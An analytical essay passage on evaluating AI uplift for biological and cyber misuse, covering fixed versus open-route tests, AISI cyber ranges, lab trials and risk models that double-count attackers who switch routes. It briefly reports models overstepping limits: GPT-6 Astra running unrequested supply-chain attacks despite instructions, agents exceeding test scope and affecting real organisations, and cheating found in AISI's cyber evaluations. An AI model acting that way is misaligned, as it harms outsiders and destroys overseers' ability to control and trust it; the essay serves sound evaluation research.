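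Their best evidence concerns the second failing. On CyberSecEval 2, a set of cyber tests, GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of the flaws of one common type. When other researchers gave the same model better tools and a better procedure, it exploited 71% at the first attempt and all of them when it could try repeatedly. The first result was far too low even though the flaws were on the evaluators' list from the start. If a route isn't on the list, evaluators have no score to improve on.

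Evaluators can work with a version of the model that has no safety training, or train it further on dangerous tasks, which attackers usually can't do. Barnett and Thiergart think this probably lets evaluators search for routes to harm better than amateurs can, but perhaps not better than states. Evaluators lose this advantage if someone steals the model or the developer releases its parameters.

Attackers also outnumber evaluators. Suppose evaluators have a 90% chance of finding a dangerous route, and each of ten attackers, working independently, has a 20% chance. The chance that at least one attacker finds the route is 89%, so there is a 9% chance that an attacker finds it and the evaluators miss it. With a hundred attackers, the chance that at least one finds it is almost 100%, so attackers would find nearly every route that the evaluators miss.

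This calculation overstates the danger in one respect, because an attacker who thinks of a route may lack the money or skill to complete it. Barnett and Thiergart's standard, which covers every threat that attackers could exploit, is therefore stricter than a release decision requires. A developer can tolerate a missed route if it would add little to what attackers can already do.

The search also continues after release, when attackers can use the model itself to look for routes. A developer that runs the model on its own servers can watch for signs of this and add safeguards when it discovers a route it had missed. A developer that has released an open-weight model can't add safeguards to copies that people have already downloaded.

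## Tests that leave the route open

Evaluators who set only a goal depend less on their own list of routes, because the people or the model taking the test can come up with others. In a fixed-route test, an evaluator could tell the locked-out owner to get the spare key from her neighbour and time how long that takes. If he wanted an open-route test, he could tell her only to get inside, then see whether she thinks of the caretaker.

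Most real tests fix some choices and leave others open. These choices can include the order of the stages, the method at each stage, the tools, the AI model and the starting point. Anyone who wants to know what a result implies about untested routes has to check which choices were fixed, because a test can record only the substitutions it allowed.

### What an open test measures

In Case 1 of the earlier example, an AI model raises the chance of success on Route B from 4% to 25%, while Route A stays at 10%. The true uplift is 15 points, but a test of either route alone would give a different figure. If the evaluators set only the goal and all participants pick the best route available to them, the group without AI takes Route A and the group with AI takes Route B, so the test measures the full 15 points.

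People don't always pick the best route. If only 40% of the AI group discover Route B and the rest stay on Route A, the group succeeds 16% of the time and the measured uplift shrinks to 6 points. That figure may be right for attackers who resemble the participants and have as little time, but it is too low for an attacker who would keep looking. Bad choices in the group without AI inflate the measured uplift. If half of that group take Route B, their success rate falls to 7%, and an AI group that chooses well appears to gain 18 points. Because an open test can understate uplift, it doesn't give the upper bound that an inability argument needs either.

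Evaluators can also record which route each person took, but these records are easy to misread. Suppose the ten most skilled people in the AI group try Route C and four succeed, while nobody without AI tries it. The 40% success rate reflects their skill as well as the route and the model, and the evaluators can't compare it with a rate for people without AI. If nobody in either group tries Route C, the test doesn't show whether the route is hopeless or just hard to think of.

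### A fixed sequence of laboratory tasks

The largest public trial of AI help for novices in a biology laboratory required everyone to follow one sequence of tasks. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on five tasks that together model one biological workflow. They were randomly assigned to two groups: 77 had the internet and the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 had the internet alone. The main measure was whether a participant completed the three core tasks.

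Four people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five without it (6.6%), a difference that could easily be due to chance. The AI group had a higher success rate on four of the five tasks, though none of the differences was statistically significant among all participants. The AI group also had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked.

Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks in an analysis they had not planned in advance. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The data are compatible with anything from AI making success about a quarter less likely to making it about 2.6 times as likely.

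The trial was too small for the completion rates it produced. Its designers had expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to finish. They calculate that, at the internet group's actual rate, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Its null result is good evidence against a dramatic effect on this sequence, but weak evidence against a moderate one.

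Hong and colleagues left part of the route open. They stated only each task's objective and gave no instructions, so participants had to find a method and pick the right materials from a stock list that included irrelevant ones. Participants in the AI group could also switch freely between models. The result therefore already reflects changes of method and AI model within a task.

Participants in the trial could not have scored by switching to a different workflow, even if they had worked out that it would be easier. If the best help an AI model could give was to advise against this sequence and suggest another, the trial would have recorded no uplift. The trial also left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, so it provides no evidence about AI's help with those stages on any route.

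Even the limited freedom in the trial made the results harder to interpret. Participants could choose which task to work on, and some tasks became available only after they had completed others. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that they therefore can't cleanly separate AI's effect on a single task from the effects of when people attempted it and who they were.

The result is also limited evidence about newer models. Participants had access to GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 only in the last weeks of the trial. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their figures as a worst-case estimate. They note that specialised biology models released since then make fewer of the errors that held participants back, and they expect novices' ability to get help from AI to change. However, both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, which suggests that they partly needed a demonstration.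 A model that writes better answers would not necessarily provide one.

### Attack plans on paper

An older study gave its participants more choice of means but stopped at the planning stage. In *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (2024), Mouton and colleagues at the RAND Corporation, a US research organisation, asked teams to plan a biological attack. The 45 participants had varying experience of biology and of language models, according to *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2024). The researchers randomly assigned teams to use either the internet alone or the internet and a language model. Plans from the teams with a model did not score significantly higher.

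A table of past studies in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* has an entry that matches this study. It lists 15 teams, four to six per condition, whose plans were scored for viability. The teams with AI scored 6% lower than the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Because the teams wrote their own plans, a model could raise a team's score by suggesting a better route. Hong and colleagues' trial had no way to measure that kind of help. But a viability score reduces a whole plan to one number, and averaging the scores can hide what matters most for misuse. Suppose five teams without AI all score 3, while four teams with AI score 2 and a fifth scores 7. Both groups average 3, although one team with AI has a much more workable plan. The averages also don't show whether teams with AI chose different routes from teams without it, so analysts would have to compare the kinds of plan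 in each group.

*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* lists the study among those too small to detect the effects they were looking for. Peppin and colleagues point out that information is only an early part of what an attack requires, and that nobody had tested how better information affects the later stages. A team might write a better plan without becoming more able to carry it out.

Peppin and colleagues also object that no team had a language model but no internet access, so the study couldn't show how well a model works by itself. This gap seems less serious, because real attackers can use the internet too, and a study of uplift should compare what they could do before the model arrived with what they can do afterwards.

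RAND's researchers presented their findings as exploratory and did not rule out that more capable models would help. Their result is now mainly of historical interest. In a later trial listed in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Anthropic had people draft plans for acquiring biological weapons, and those who used Claude Opus 4 scored 2.5 times as high as those without AI. The difference was statistically significant, although the list gives no sample size.

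RAND's teams could choose among routes but never tried one, while Hong and colleagues' participants did the laboratory work but on only one route. A biology test that let participants both choose a route and carry it out would come close to letting them cause the harm.

### Networks with and without a planted route

A simulated cyberattack can be open on both counts because evaluators can let it run to the end without damaging a real system. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) builds practice networks called cyber ranges for this purpose.

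The cyber range The Last Ones simulates a 32-step attack on a company network that AISI estimates would take a human about 20 hours. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported the first complete solutions. Anthropic's Mythos Preview finished the range in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished the range in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. The models began with access to the network, and the range had no active defenders.

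The Last Ones has one route that its designers planted, but whether these attacks could have taken another is harder to establish. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes the range as a single chain of 32 steps, grouped into nine milestones that determine the score. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that when AISI introduced a harder range, Zero Energy, in December 2026, it said that the new range, unlike The Last Ones, had no deliberately planted route.

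The Last Ones may contain routes that its designers didn't intend, like the shortcuts Gemini 3 Pro found in Google DeepMind's challenges. But the scoring measures progress along the planned chain, so a model that found a different way in but didn't reach the goal could get little credit. The Last Ones is therefore best treated as a fixed-route test of whether a model can link many stages, even though the model has to find the steps for itself.

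Zero Energy leaves the route much more open. AISI gave the models a goal "and nothing else", according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). The goal was to take control of the research part of a well-protected company network. The models devised new techniques and built or repaired their own tools.

| Range | Planted route | Model | Complete solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
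| The Last Ones | Yes | Claude Mythos Preview, April | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Yes | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Yes | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | No | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | No | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
| Zero Energy | No | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

The figure for GPT-6 Astra excludes one run that an unrelated technical fault cut short. AISI spent five months building the range and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. The table doesn't show the effect of a planted route, because the two ranges also differ in their defences and AISI reported different models on each.

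A success on an open range proves that the network has at least one route its designers did not plant and that the model can find it. A failure, such as GPT-5.6 Sol's, is much weaker evidence because it shows only that the model found no route within the limits of the test. The number of successes also doesn't show how many routes there are. If all 23 successful runs used the same weakness, fixing it might stop every one of them. An evaluator could check this by closing off the route a model had used and running the test again.

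One stage was also easier than AISI intended because a setup error gave the models more access to internal systems at the start, though no passwords or other credentials (Mathur, *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*). The results therefore provide little evidence about how well the models could have broken in from outside. AISI plans to test the next version from one starting point outside the network and one inside.

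The range also had no human or AI team responding to the attack. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards too, so the test measures what the models can do, not what the public could get them to do.

The security company Irregular, working with OpenAI, tested models on real software and devices instead of a simulated company. In its FrontierCyber tests, the model gets a security objective for a particular target, with no planted flaw and no set way to attack. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Some of Astra's solutions relied on previously unknown flaws, which no evaluator could have listed in advance.

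The two models were much closer on Irregular's narrower tasks, with average success rates of 100% and 94% on simulated network attacks and 52% and 51% on avoiding detection. Evaluators using only those two sets of tasks would have missed most of the improvement. The difference in openness could explain the smaller gaps, but GPT-5.6 Sol was also already near the maximum on the network attacks, which left its successor little room to improve.

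In FrontierCyber and Zero Energy, the model can choose how to attack a target but not which target to attack. A criminal who wants money can give up on a well-defended company and choose another, but a model that fails a challenge can't switch to another target.

Models can also leave the route that evaluators have in mind when nobody wants them to. In September 2026, AISI found that GPT-6 Astra completed an unrequested attack on simulated outside software in 29.2% of runs, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026).

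### What the comparison group may use

AISI did not measure how much the models in Zero Energy would help a human attacker (their uplift). Measuring uplift requires a control arm, a group of people who attempt the same task without the AI model. An uplift test accounts only for the non-AI substitutes that this group is allowed to use.

*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* recommends three conditions: people working without AI but with the resources they would normally have, people working with the AI model, and the model working alone. If the model does as well alone as with a person, the person may only be passing on its answers, and the attacker's own skill may matter little.

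In an early study from 2023, Soice and colleagues had three small groups of students use chatbots to plan a biological attack, and concluded that such models would make dangerous agents widely accessible. But Peppin and colleagues point out that the study had no control group using only the internet. The students might have found the same information with a search engine, in which case the chatbots added nothing.

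Hong and colleagues gave their control group search engines, databases, textbooks and videos. They blocked AI models, including the AI summaries in search results, and after the trial only 4 of the 76 people in the group reported occasional AI use. They also blocked email and messaging in both groups, and let participants read discussion forums but not post on them. The trial therefore excluded one of the main non-AI substitutes available to real attackers, which is asking other people for help.

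Banning participants from asking other people for help can push the measured uplift in either direction. Suppose a novice succeeds 10% of the time alone, 20% with advice from a knowledgeable acquaintance, 20% with an AI model and 22% with both. The model's uplift is 10 points if nobody may ask the acquaintance and 2 points if everyone may. But if the model's advice is useful only to someone with an acquaintance who can spot its mistakes, the ban will make the model look less useful than it is.

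Evaluators also have to decide which routes the control group may take. In Case 2 of the earlier example, an AI model raises the chance of success on Route C from 2% to 8%, while Route A offers a 10% chance without the model. A control group with every tool except AI still succeeds only 2% of the time if it has to use Route C. Giving the group a search engine accounts for other sources of information on Route C, but not for the attacker's option to use Route A instead.

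This matters even more for the uplift ratio that *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* proposes, which is performance with AI divided by performance without it. A ratio of 1 means the model doesn't help. In Case 1, the ratio is 1 on Route A and 6.25 on Route B, but 2.5 when both groups can choose their best route. If Route B were impossible without AI, its ratio would be infinite. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* treats an infinite ratio as a "novel-capability flag" that calls for the highest level of scrutiny. A test of Route B alone would raise that flag even though the attacker already had a 10% chance of reaching the same goal by Route A.

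If the evaluators' instructions describe Routes A, B and C to everyone at the start, the results will exclude any benefit a model provides by telling people about a route they didn't know. Leaving the routes out of the instructions keeps that benefit in the results, but the results will also depend on which routes people happen to think of. Evaluators should probably describe the routes when studying attackers who already know the field, but not when studying beginners.

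### What open designs cost

Open tests need many more people, because the measured effect shrinks when participants pick different routes. In Case 1, if everyone chooses the best route, the evaluators compare success rates of 10% and 25%. The standard formula gives about 160 people per group for a 95% chance of detecting that difference at the 5% significance level. If only 40% of the AI group find Route B, the evaluators compare 10% with 16% and need about 810 people per group.

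Results from small trials can vary a lot. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* lists two Anthropic trials of attack planning with the same model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The uplift ratio was 2.1 in one trial, which was statistically significant, and 1.5 in the other, which was not. Four of the nine evaluations in the list give no sample size, and only one has publicly available data.

For this reason, *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* advises against treating a non-significant difference as evidence of safety. It recommends an equivalence test, in which researchers state in advance how large an effect would worry them, such as a ratio of 5, and then check whether the data rule it out. The trial by Hong and colleagues rules out a ratio of 5 on its main measure, where the 95% interval for the ratio runs from 0.24 to 2.62, but it does not rule out a doubling. In an open trial, the result of such a test would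 apply only to people who search for routes about as well as the participants did.

Evaluators could get the benefits of both designs by assigning some people to each route and letting others choose. The assigned groups would show how well each route works, including routes that few people pick, and the free groups would show which routes people pick with and without AI. With three routes, this takes eight groups. At 160 people each, that comes to 1,280 people, more than eight times as many as Hong and colleagues recruited. An eight-week laboratory trial of that size would probably cost too much. In cyber tests of a model working alone, evaluators can run the model more times instead. The median successful run on Zero Energy cost $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra.

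Scoring also becomes harder, because evaluators have to compare different plans or attacks on one scale. Hong and colleagues could set a measurable standard for each task before the trial. RAND's judges had to assess whatever the teams came up with, and a judge may give a plan a low score just because it is unfamiliar. Cyber ranges avoid part of this problem, since a model either reaches the goal or doesn't, but evaluators still have to decide which ways of reaching it count. In July 2026, AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Exploiting a fault in the test equipment shows nothing about the route the model was supposed to attempt, but a model that exploits a weakness the designers overlooked in the simulated network may have found the kind of route an open test is meant to reveal.

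Leaving the route open can also be dangerous. In another set of cyber tests in July 2026, AISI gave models live internet access so that they could download tools and work more like human attackers. AISI reports that agents went beyond what the test allowed in 10 of 122 runs, and that some of their actions affected real people and organisations. The instructions named the networks to attack and several systems to leave alone, but did not explain what the agents were allowed to do on the internet. According to OpenAI's own account, AISI considers this omission a possible contributing cause.

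The institute ran Zero Energy without internet access, which protects outsiders but also removes every route that depends on an outside tool, service or person. In biology studies with human participants, evaluators could instead let people choose a route on paper, as RAND did, and then build safe proxy tasks for the stages that people with AI chose more often than people without it.

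## Combining routes into one risk estimate

A developer makes one decision about release, so someone has to combine the test results for different routes in a risk model. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) defines risk modeling as detailed scenario building and risk estimation together. A scenario is usually one kind of attacker taking one route. The analyst estimates the expected harm per year in each scenario and adds up the estimates.

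The easiest mistake to make in this sum is double-counting attackers. Analysts usually estimate the number of attackers separately for each route, so someone who switches routes can be counted twice.

### Counting the same attackers twice

Suppose 100 attackers each make one attempt a year by Route A, which succeeds 10% of the time, so they cause 10 harmful events a year. A new AI model then raises the chance of success on Route B to 20%, and 60 of the attackers switch to it. They succeed 12 times, while the 40 who stay on Route A succeed 4 times. The total rises from 10 to 16, an increase of 6. An analyst who studied only Route B would report an increase of 12, because they would miss the 6 fewer events on Route A.

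If the 60 people on Route B are all new attackers, Route A still produces 10 events and the total is 22, so the correct increase is 12. If half are new and half switched from Route A, the increase is 9.

Attackers who take up Route B without giving up Route A count as new for this purpose, because the number of events on Route A does not fall. Other people may also replace the attackers who switch. If 30 newcomers do so on Route A and succeed as often as the people they replace, events on that route fall by three instead of six, and the total rises by nine.

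Differences in harm between routes can reverse the result. Suppose a successful attack does three units of harm on Route A and one unit on Route B. The 60 switchers then cause 12 units of harm instead of 18, so total harm falls by 6 units even though there are six more successful attacks. Sixty new attackers on Route B would have added 12 units.

The analyst can avoid counting anyone twice by listing what each group would do with and without the model. This table also includes 900 people who would attack only if the model made attacking easier.

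| Without the model | With the model: Route A | With the model: Route B | With the model: no attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Route A: 100 people | 40 | 60 | 0 |
| No attack: 900 people | 0 | 30 | 870 |

Each row has to add up to the size of the group, so nobody can appear on two routes. Route B now has 90 attackers and 18 successes, Route A has four successes, and total successes have risen from 10 to 22. Six of the 12 additional successes come from people who switched routes and six from people who would not otherwise have attacked.

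### Six factors for one scenario

Righetti's model of epidemic terrorism by individuals and groups of up to five shows how an analyst can get from a test result to an annual risk. He counts an outbreak as an epidemic if it kills more than 10,000 people. The model multiplies six factors:

- the number of people with a given level of education and enough money
- the share of them who could do the laboratory work
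- the share of those who could also overcome practical obstacles, such as avoiding detection
- the share of the remaining people who would try in a given year
- the chance that an attempt leads to an epidemic
- the number of deaths if it does.

He makes separate estimates for people with a doctorate in laboratory biology, science and engineering graduates, and everyone else. The evidence is good for the number of graduates and the severity of natural epidemics, but poor for how many people would attempt an attack. To estimate how many would, he compares past terrorist cases, other rare kinds of violence, and a survey of 46 experts and 22 superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records). Like the DHS analysts in the bioterrorism dispute, he uses estimates of the attackers' choices as inputs instead of calculating those choices from the attackers' goals.

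Righetti then models a future AI system that passes two thresholds. In one trial, it raises the share of science graduates who complete a laboratory procedure by 10 percentage points. In another, expert judges rate attack plans made with its help as satisfactory. He therefore raises the graduates' laboratory success rate in the model from about 1% to 11%. He also doubles the rate for people with biology doctorates, and doubles the share of the other two groups who would try, because people may be more willing to attempt something if they know AI can help.

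The number of people able to carry out such an attack rises from 89,000 to 981,000, and the annual chance of an epidemic rises from 0.15% to 1.0%. The chance rises proportionally less than the number of people because most of those who gain the ability belong to groups less likely to try. These figures assume no additional safeguards. They come from simulations that repeatedly draw each factor from a range of plausible values, and multiplying the rounded inputs in the summary table does not reproduce them.

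Six subject experts and five superforecasters reviewed the model and gave their own estimates. The table shows the middle estimates, with 90% ranges in brackets.

| | Annual chance, baseline | Annual chance, with AI | Deaths per year, baseline | Deaths per year, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Righetti | 0.15% (0.02–1.4%) | 1.0% (0.15–13%) | 2,000 (146–35,000) | 14,000 (1,200–305,000) |
| All eleven reviewers | 0.1% (0.01–1%) | 0.6% (0.1–3.3%) | 2,000 (100–68,000) | 8,000 (550–250,000) |
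| The six experts | 0.2% (0.01–1%) | 0.6% (0.08–4.3%) | 5,000 (58–237,000) | 7,000 (500–550,000) |

Righetti describes the reviewers' middle estimates as similar to his own, which is fair given how wide the ranges are. But a release decision depends on the increase in deaths, and the estimates differ more on that. Subtracting the middle estimates gives 12,000 additional deaths a year for Righetti, 6,000 for all the reviewers and 2,000 for the experts. These differences only roughly indicate the increase each reviewer had in mind.

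The agreement is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the reviewers had read a draft with his reasoning before they answered. He acknowledges that this risked anchoring them to his numbers. Even so, some reviewers' ranges for the same factor did not overlap. Uncertainty grew with each step away from the test results. The typical range was about tenfold for the number of people, a hundredfold for the chance of an epidemic and a thousandfold for expected deaths.

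Much of the increase depends on two factors rising together. If the graduates' laboratory success rate alone rises to 10%, the model gives fewer than 10,000 expected deaths a year. If the share of capable graduates who would try alone rises to one in a million, it gives fewer than 33,000. If both rise, it gives more than 100,000. Switching also enters the model through the share who would try, and Righetti expects uncertainty about that share to be harder to reduce than uncertainty about the other factors.

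### When one scenario gives a lower bound

Righetti calls his estimate a possible lower bound on the total biological risk from AI because it leaves out most of the help AI could give to states, larger groups and leading experts.

This argument assumes his estimate for the one scenario is accurate. If the true increase in that scenario is closer to the experts' 2,000 deaths than to his 12,000, the total could be below 12,000 even after adding the scenarios he left out.

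Treating the estimate for one route as a lower bound on the total harm AI adds also assumes that AI doesn't reduce the combined harm on the other routes. Suppose AI adds 12 units of expected harm on the modelled Route A, but some of the attackers responsible would otherwise have caused 5 units on Route B. The total then rises by 7 units, plus any harm that AI adds among the attackers who stay on other routes. The figure of 12 is a lower bound only if that addition is at least 5 units.

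The model has no separate figure for people who would otherwise have attacked in another way. When Righetti doubles the share of people who would try, the increase could come from new attackers or from people switching from another kind of attack. The people who become capable of the attack could also include both groups, since some of them might have tried something else without AI.

His evidence suggests that switching routes is plausible. To estimate how many people would try to cause an epidemic, he reviewed past attacks and asked whether each attacker would have chosen an epidemic weapon if one had been available. A database built by Rose Hadshar contained about two science graduates who "might have switched". He also estimates that only about 8% of people who spent a month on such a plan would persist for a year, and suggests that the rest may have other kinds of attack available. The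 Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which was too large for his scenario, tried several times to make biological weapons, failed, and turned to a chemical one. If an AI system had kept the cult working on biological weapons, a model of biological risk alone would not have counted the chemical attacks this prevented.

However, switching barely weakens the lower bound if the abandoned route would have done far less harm. Righetti cites a count of nine deaths from biological terrorist attacks from 1970 to 2019, while his model assumes about 2.5 million deaths if an attack causes an epidemic. So subtracting the harm a typical past attacker would have done hardly changes the result.

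The correction for substitution could be large if attackers switched from a route with similar potential for harm. For example, AI might allow members of a larger group to work in teams of five instead. The risk from five-person teams would then rise, while the risk from larger groups fell. Analysts who added the whole increase to an unchanged estimate for larger groups would count the same people twice.

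### Nine cyber scenarios

Murray and colleagues' December 2025 cyber report covers more routes, so movement between scenarios matters more. Each of its nine scenarios combines a kind of attacker, a target and a method. The scenarios are phishing, data theft, selling stolen access, denial of service, ransomware against small companies, ransomware against large companies, sabotage of small infrastructure sites, sabotage of large ones, and espionage.

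For each scenario, the team multiplied the number of attackers, the attempts per attacker, the chance of success and the damage per success to get an expected annual loss in dollars. They estimated these factors for a world with negligible AI help, for the best models of late 2025, and for a hypothetical model that could solve every task in two cyber benchmarks. Estimated losses were higher with the 2025 models than with negligible AI help, and higher still with the hypothetical model. The estimates for the 2025 models are now out of date.

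The 2025 models increased the expected loss in seven of the nine scenarios. The share for all cyberattacks may differ, because the team selected scenarios partly for the help they expected AI to give. They also favoured attacks that were common in the past and removed unrealistic or very similar ones.

In the other two scenarios, espionage and ransomware against large companies, the estimated loss fell. Both estimates came from language models simulating experts, and the reasoning they generated was that the AI tools of the time might mislead or slow down skilled attackers. Their ranges were also narrower and more symmetrical than the baseline's, which lowered the average, so the fall is partly a product of the method.

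Murray and colleagues could compare simulated and human experts only on ransomware against small companies. The simulated estimates of the chance of success at each stage were within 6% of the human ones on average. The simulated estimates of the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage were often lower than the human ones, by up to 70%. Because these differences multiply, the human estimate of the increase in total risk could be more than ten times the simulated one.

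Nobody knows which group was closer to the truth. One human expert gave a figure three times lower than the baseline meant as a starting point, and the simulated experts sometimes predicted that a more capable model would help less. But the gap between the two groups' estimates matters when combining the scenarios. If an analyst used human estimates for one scenario and simulated estimates for the other eight, the first could dominate the total simply because people had estimated it.

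The team advises against basing decisions on the exact numbers but thinks the results can still help with comparisons, such as deciding which risks to address first. These comparisons also need care, because the simulated experts differed most from people on quantities, including the number of attackers. If the simulated estimates of that number were too low, scenarios in which AI mainly attracts more attackers will look less serious than those in which it mainly raises the success rate.

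### No movement between the scenarios

The cyber models allow for substitution within a scenario but not between scenarios. At some stages, the attacker can try several methods and needs only one to work. At others, he has to choose one method and can't fall back on the rest.

Murray and colleagues included two pairs of scenarios to see whether AI lets attackers go after larger targets. In the ransomware pair, AI increased the number of attackers targeting small companies but barely increased the number targeting large ones. In the sabotage pair, the number attacking large sites grew relative to the number attacking small ones, especially with the hypothetical model, but successful attacks on large sites increased less. The team considers this only a possible sign that attackers are moving to larger targets.

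These results cannot show which attackers switched targets. Suppose 20 attackers leave small targets for large ones, while 20 newcomers start attacking small ones. The count for large targets rises by 20 and the count for small targets stays the same. The counts would change in the same way if nobody switched and all 20 newcomers attacked large targets. An analyst who wants only the total can ignore this difference if both counts are right and newcomers succeed as often as the people they replace. But the team estimated each count separately, and the models do not remove an attacker from one scenario when that attacker joins another.

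Criminals do change methods. Murray and colleagues mention the ransomware group Cl0p, which was known for encrypting its victims' data and threatening to publish it, but increasingly steals data without encrypting it. A model of only the original method would show a fall in attacks, even if the group was making as much money as before.

In a separate methodology paper, Murray and colleagues say they designed their approach to map all possible risk scenarios for an AI model. A complete list would keep the analyst from missing a route, but adding up the routes would still overstate the risk if the same attackers appeared on several of them. The cyber report doesn't estimate total cyber risk, and the team says that covering much more of it accurately would require many more risk models.

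### Putting results on the same scale

Even with the right number of attackers, an analyst can count harm twice when adding scenarios together, because one scenario may already include harm from another. In the cyber report, one kind of criminal steals passwords and sells them. Much of the damage comes later, so Murray and colleagues added an approximate cost for ransomware attacks that use the stolen passwords. Adding this scenario to a figure for all ransomware damage would count those attacks twice, even though different people carried out the theft and the ransomware attack.

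Multiples are also misleading. Suppose Route A causes $100 million of damage a year and AI raises this by 10%, while Route B causes $1 million and AI raises it tenfold. Route B has by far the larger multiple, but its damage rises by $9 million and Route A's by $10 million. Together they raise the total from $101 million to $120 million, or about 19%. An attack that nobody attempts today has a baseline of zero, so its multiple is undefined. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that choosing realistic numbers for such attacks is a different problem from estimating how AI changes existing attacks.

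To add harms together, the analyst also has to put them in the same unit. A 1% chance of an epidemic can't be added to an annual loss from ransomware. Righetti converts deaths into money at about $8.75 million per life, which makes 12,000 deaths a year equivalent to about $100 billion. The total then depends on a disputed value for a life. Reporting deaths and money separately avoids this.

Adding the middle estimates for several scenarios can seriously understate the total when the estimates are very uncertain, as Righetti's are. Suppose Routes A and B are independent, and the harm from each is equally likely to be 1, 2 or 6 units. The middle value for each route is 2, but the middle value for their sum is 7, not 4. Averages do add up correctly, with 3 for each route and 6 for the total.

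The chance of the worst result also depends on whether the routes share their uncertainties. If whatever makes Route A worse also makes Route B worse, the total is equally likely to be 2, 4 or 12 units. The average is still 6, but the chance of 12 is one in three instead of one in nine. This could easily happen with AI misuse, since one capability may help on several routes.

### What to disclose about switching

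Analysts should list the routes their risk estimate covers, explain why they chose them, and list the known routes they left out. For each route, they should report the number of attackers with and without the model. They should also report how many of the additional attackers are new, how many would otherwise have used another route, and whether people who start using one route stop using another.

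Righetti and Murray et al. both disclose a great deal about their models' scope and inputs, and Righetti provides an interactive version that lets readers enter their own figures. But neither model has a separate input for attackers who switch from other routes.

Because there is so little evidence on switching, the report should give a range from no switching to full switching. In the example with 100 attackers on Route A, the increase is zero if none switch, 6 events a year if 60 do, and 10 if all do. The 30 new attackers on Route B add another 6 in each case. The analyst could report 12 additional events a year, with a range of 6 to 16, and explain that the estimate of 12 is based on 60 attackers switching.

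Full switching doesn't always give the highest harm estimate. If a success on Route A does three times as much harm as one on Route B, total harm is lowest when everyone switches to Route B. The report should therefore give the estimates for no switching and full switching, instead of calling one of them the worst case. With more than two routes, it also has to specify how attackers choose among them, because the route most likely to succeed may not be the most harmful.

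The range may need to extend beyond these two ends if a route's success rate depends on how many people take it. For example, a rush to Route B could alert defenders and make that route harder for everyone.

Asking experts about switching adds work to an already demanding process. Murray and colleagues needed 50 estimates from each human expert for one ransomware scenario, and nine scenarios allow 72 moves from one to another. But the team assigns each scenario to one of five levels of attacker skill and resources, and only ten moves remain if attackers stay at their own level. That count excludes people whom AI helps to reach a higher level, so the analyst would have to add the most plausible of those moves.

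If the experts can't agree on numbers, the analyst can use broad bands instead. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* gives the example of the UK's National Risk Register, which places threats on a grid of likelihood and impact. If the estimates for no switching and full switching fall in the same band, the decision probably doesn't depend on how many attackers switch. If they fall in different bands, evidence about switching could change the decision and is worth collecting.

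## When another AI model is the alternative

An attacker can keep the same route to harm and get help from a different AI model. If a rival company's model would help just as much, a developer can argue that releasing its own model adds almost no risk. The dispute over this argument began with open-weight models, which a developer can't take back once people have downloaded them. Developers of closed models now use versions of the argument too.

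### The case for comparing models

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) argues that analysts should judge open-weight models by their marginal risk compared with closed models and older technology, such as web search. For example, a model that repeats biological facts from Wikipedia adds no new risk.

The analysis has six steps. The analyst names the threat and the attacker, then describes the risk and the defences that would exist without open-weight models. The remaining steps are to look for evidence that these models add to the risk, assess how easily defenders could respond, and state the analysis's assumptions and uncertainties.

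When Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps, they found six incomplete. They added that an incomplete study isn't necessarily wrong. But it can't show by itself whether open-weight models increase the risk.

The paper applies its method to two cases and reaches opposite conclusions. It judges the marginal risk from automated searches for software flaws to be low, because attackers already had tools for this and defenders could use the new models too. It judges the marginal risk from fake intimate images of real people to be considerable, because users could adapt open-weight models to depict a particular person and easily get around any safeguards. The method therefore doesn't automatically favour release, although several of the paper's 25 authors worked for organisations that publish or host open-weight models, including Meta and Hugging Face.

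The first of those judgements was made in February 2024 on the assumption that better models would not dramatically change the balance between attackers and defenders. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* described a model that can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. An analyst would have to redo the comparison before relying on it today.

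Under the best-route formula, a model's marginal risk is the attacker's best chance of success with every model available, minus his best chance with every model except this one. In Case 1, an AI model raised the attacker's best chance from 10% to 25%. If a rival's model already gave him a 22% chance, the first model's marginal risk would be only 3 percentage points.

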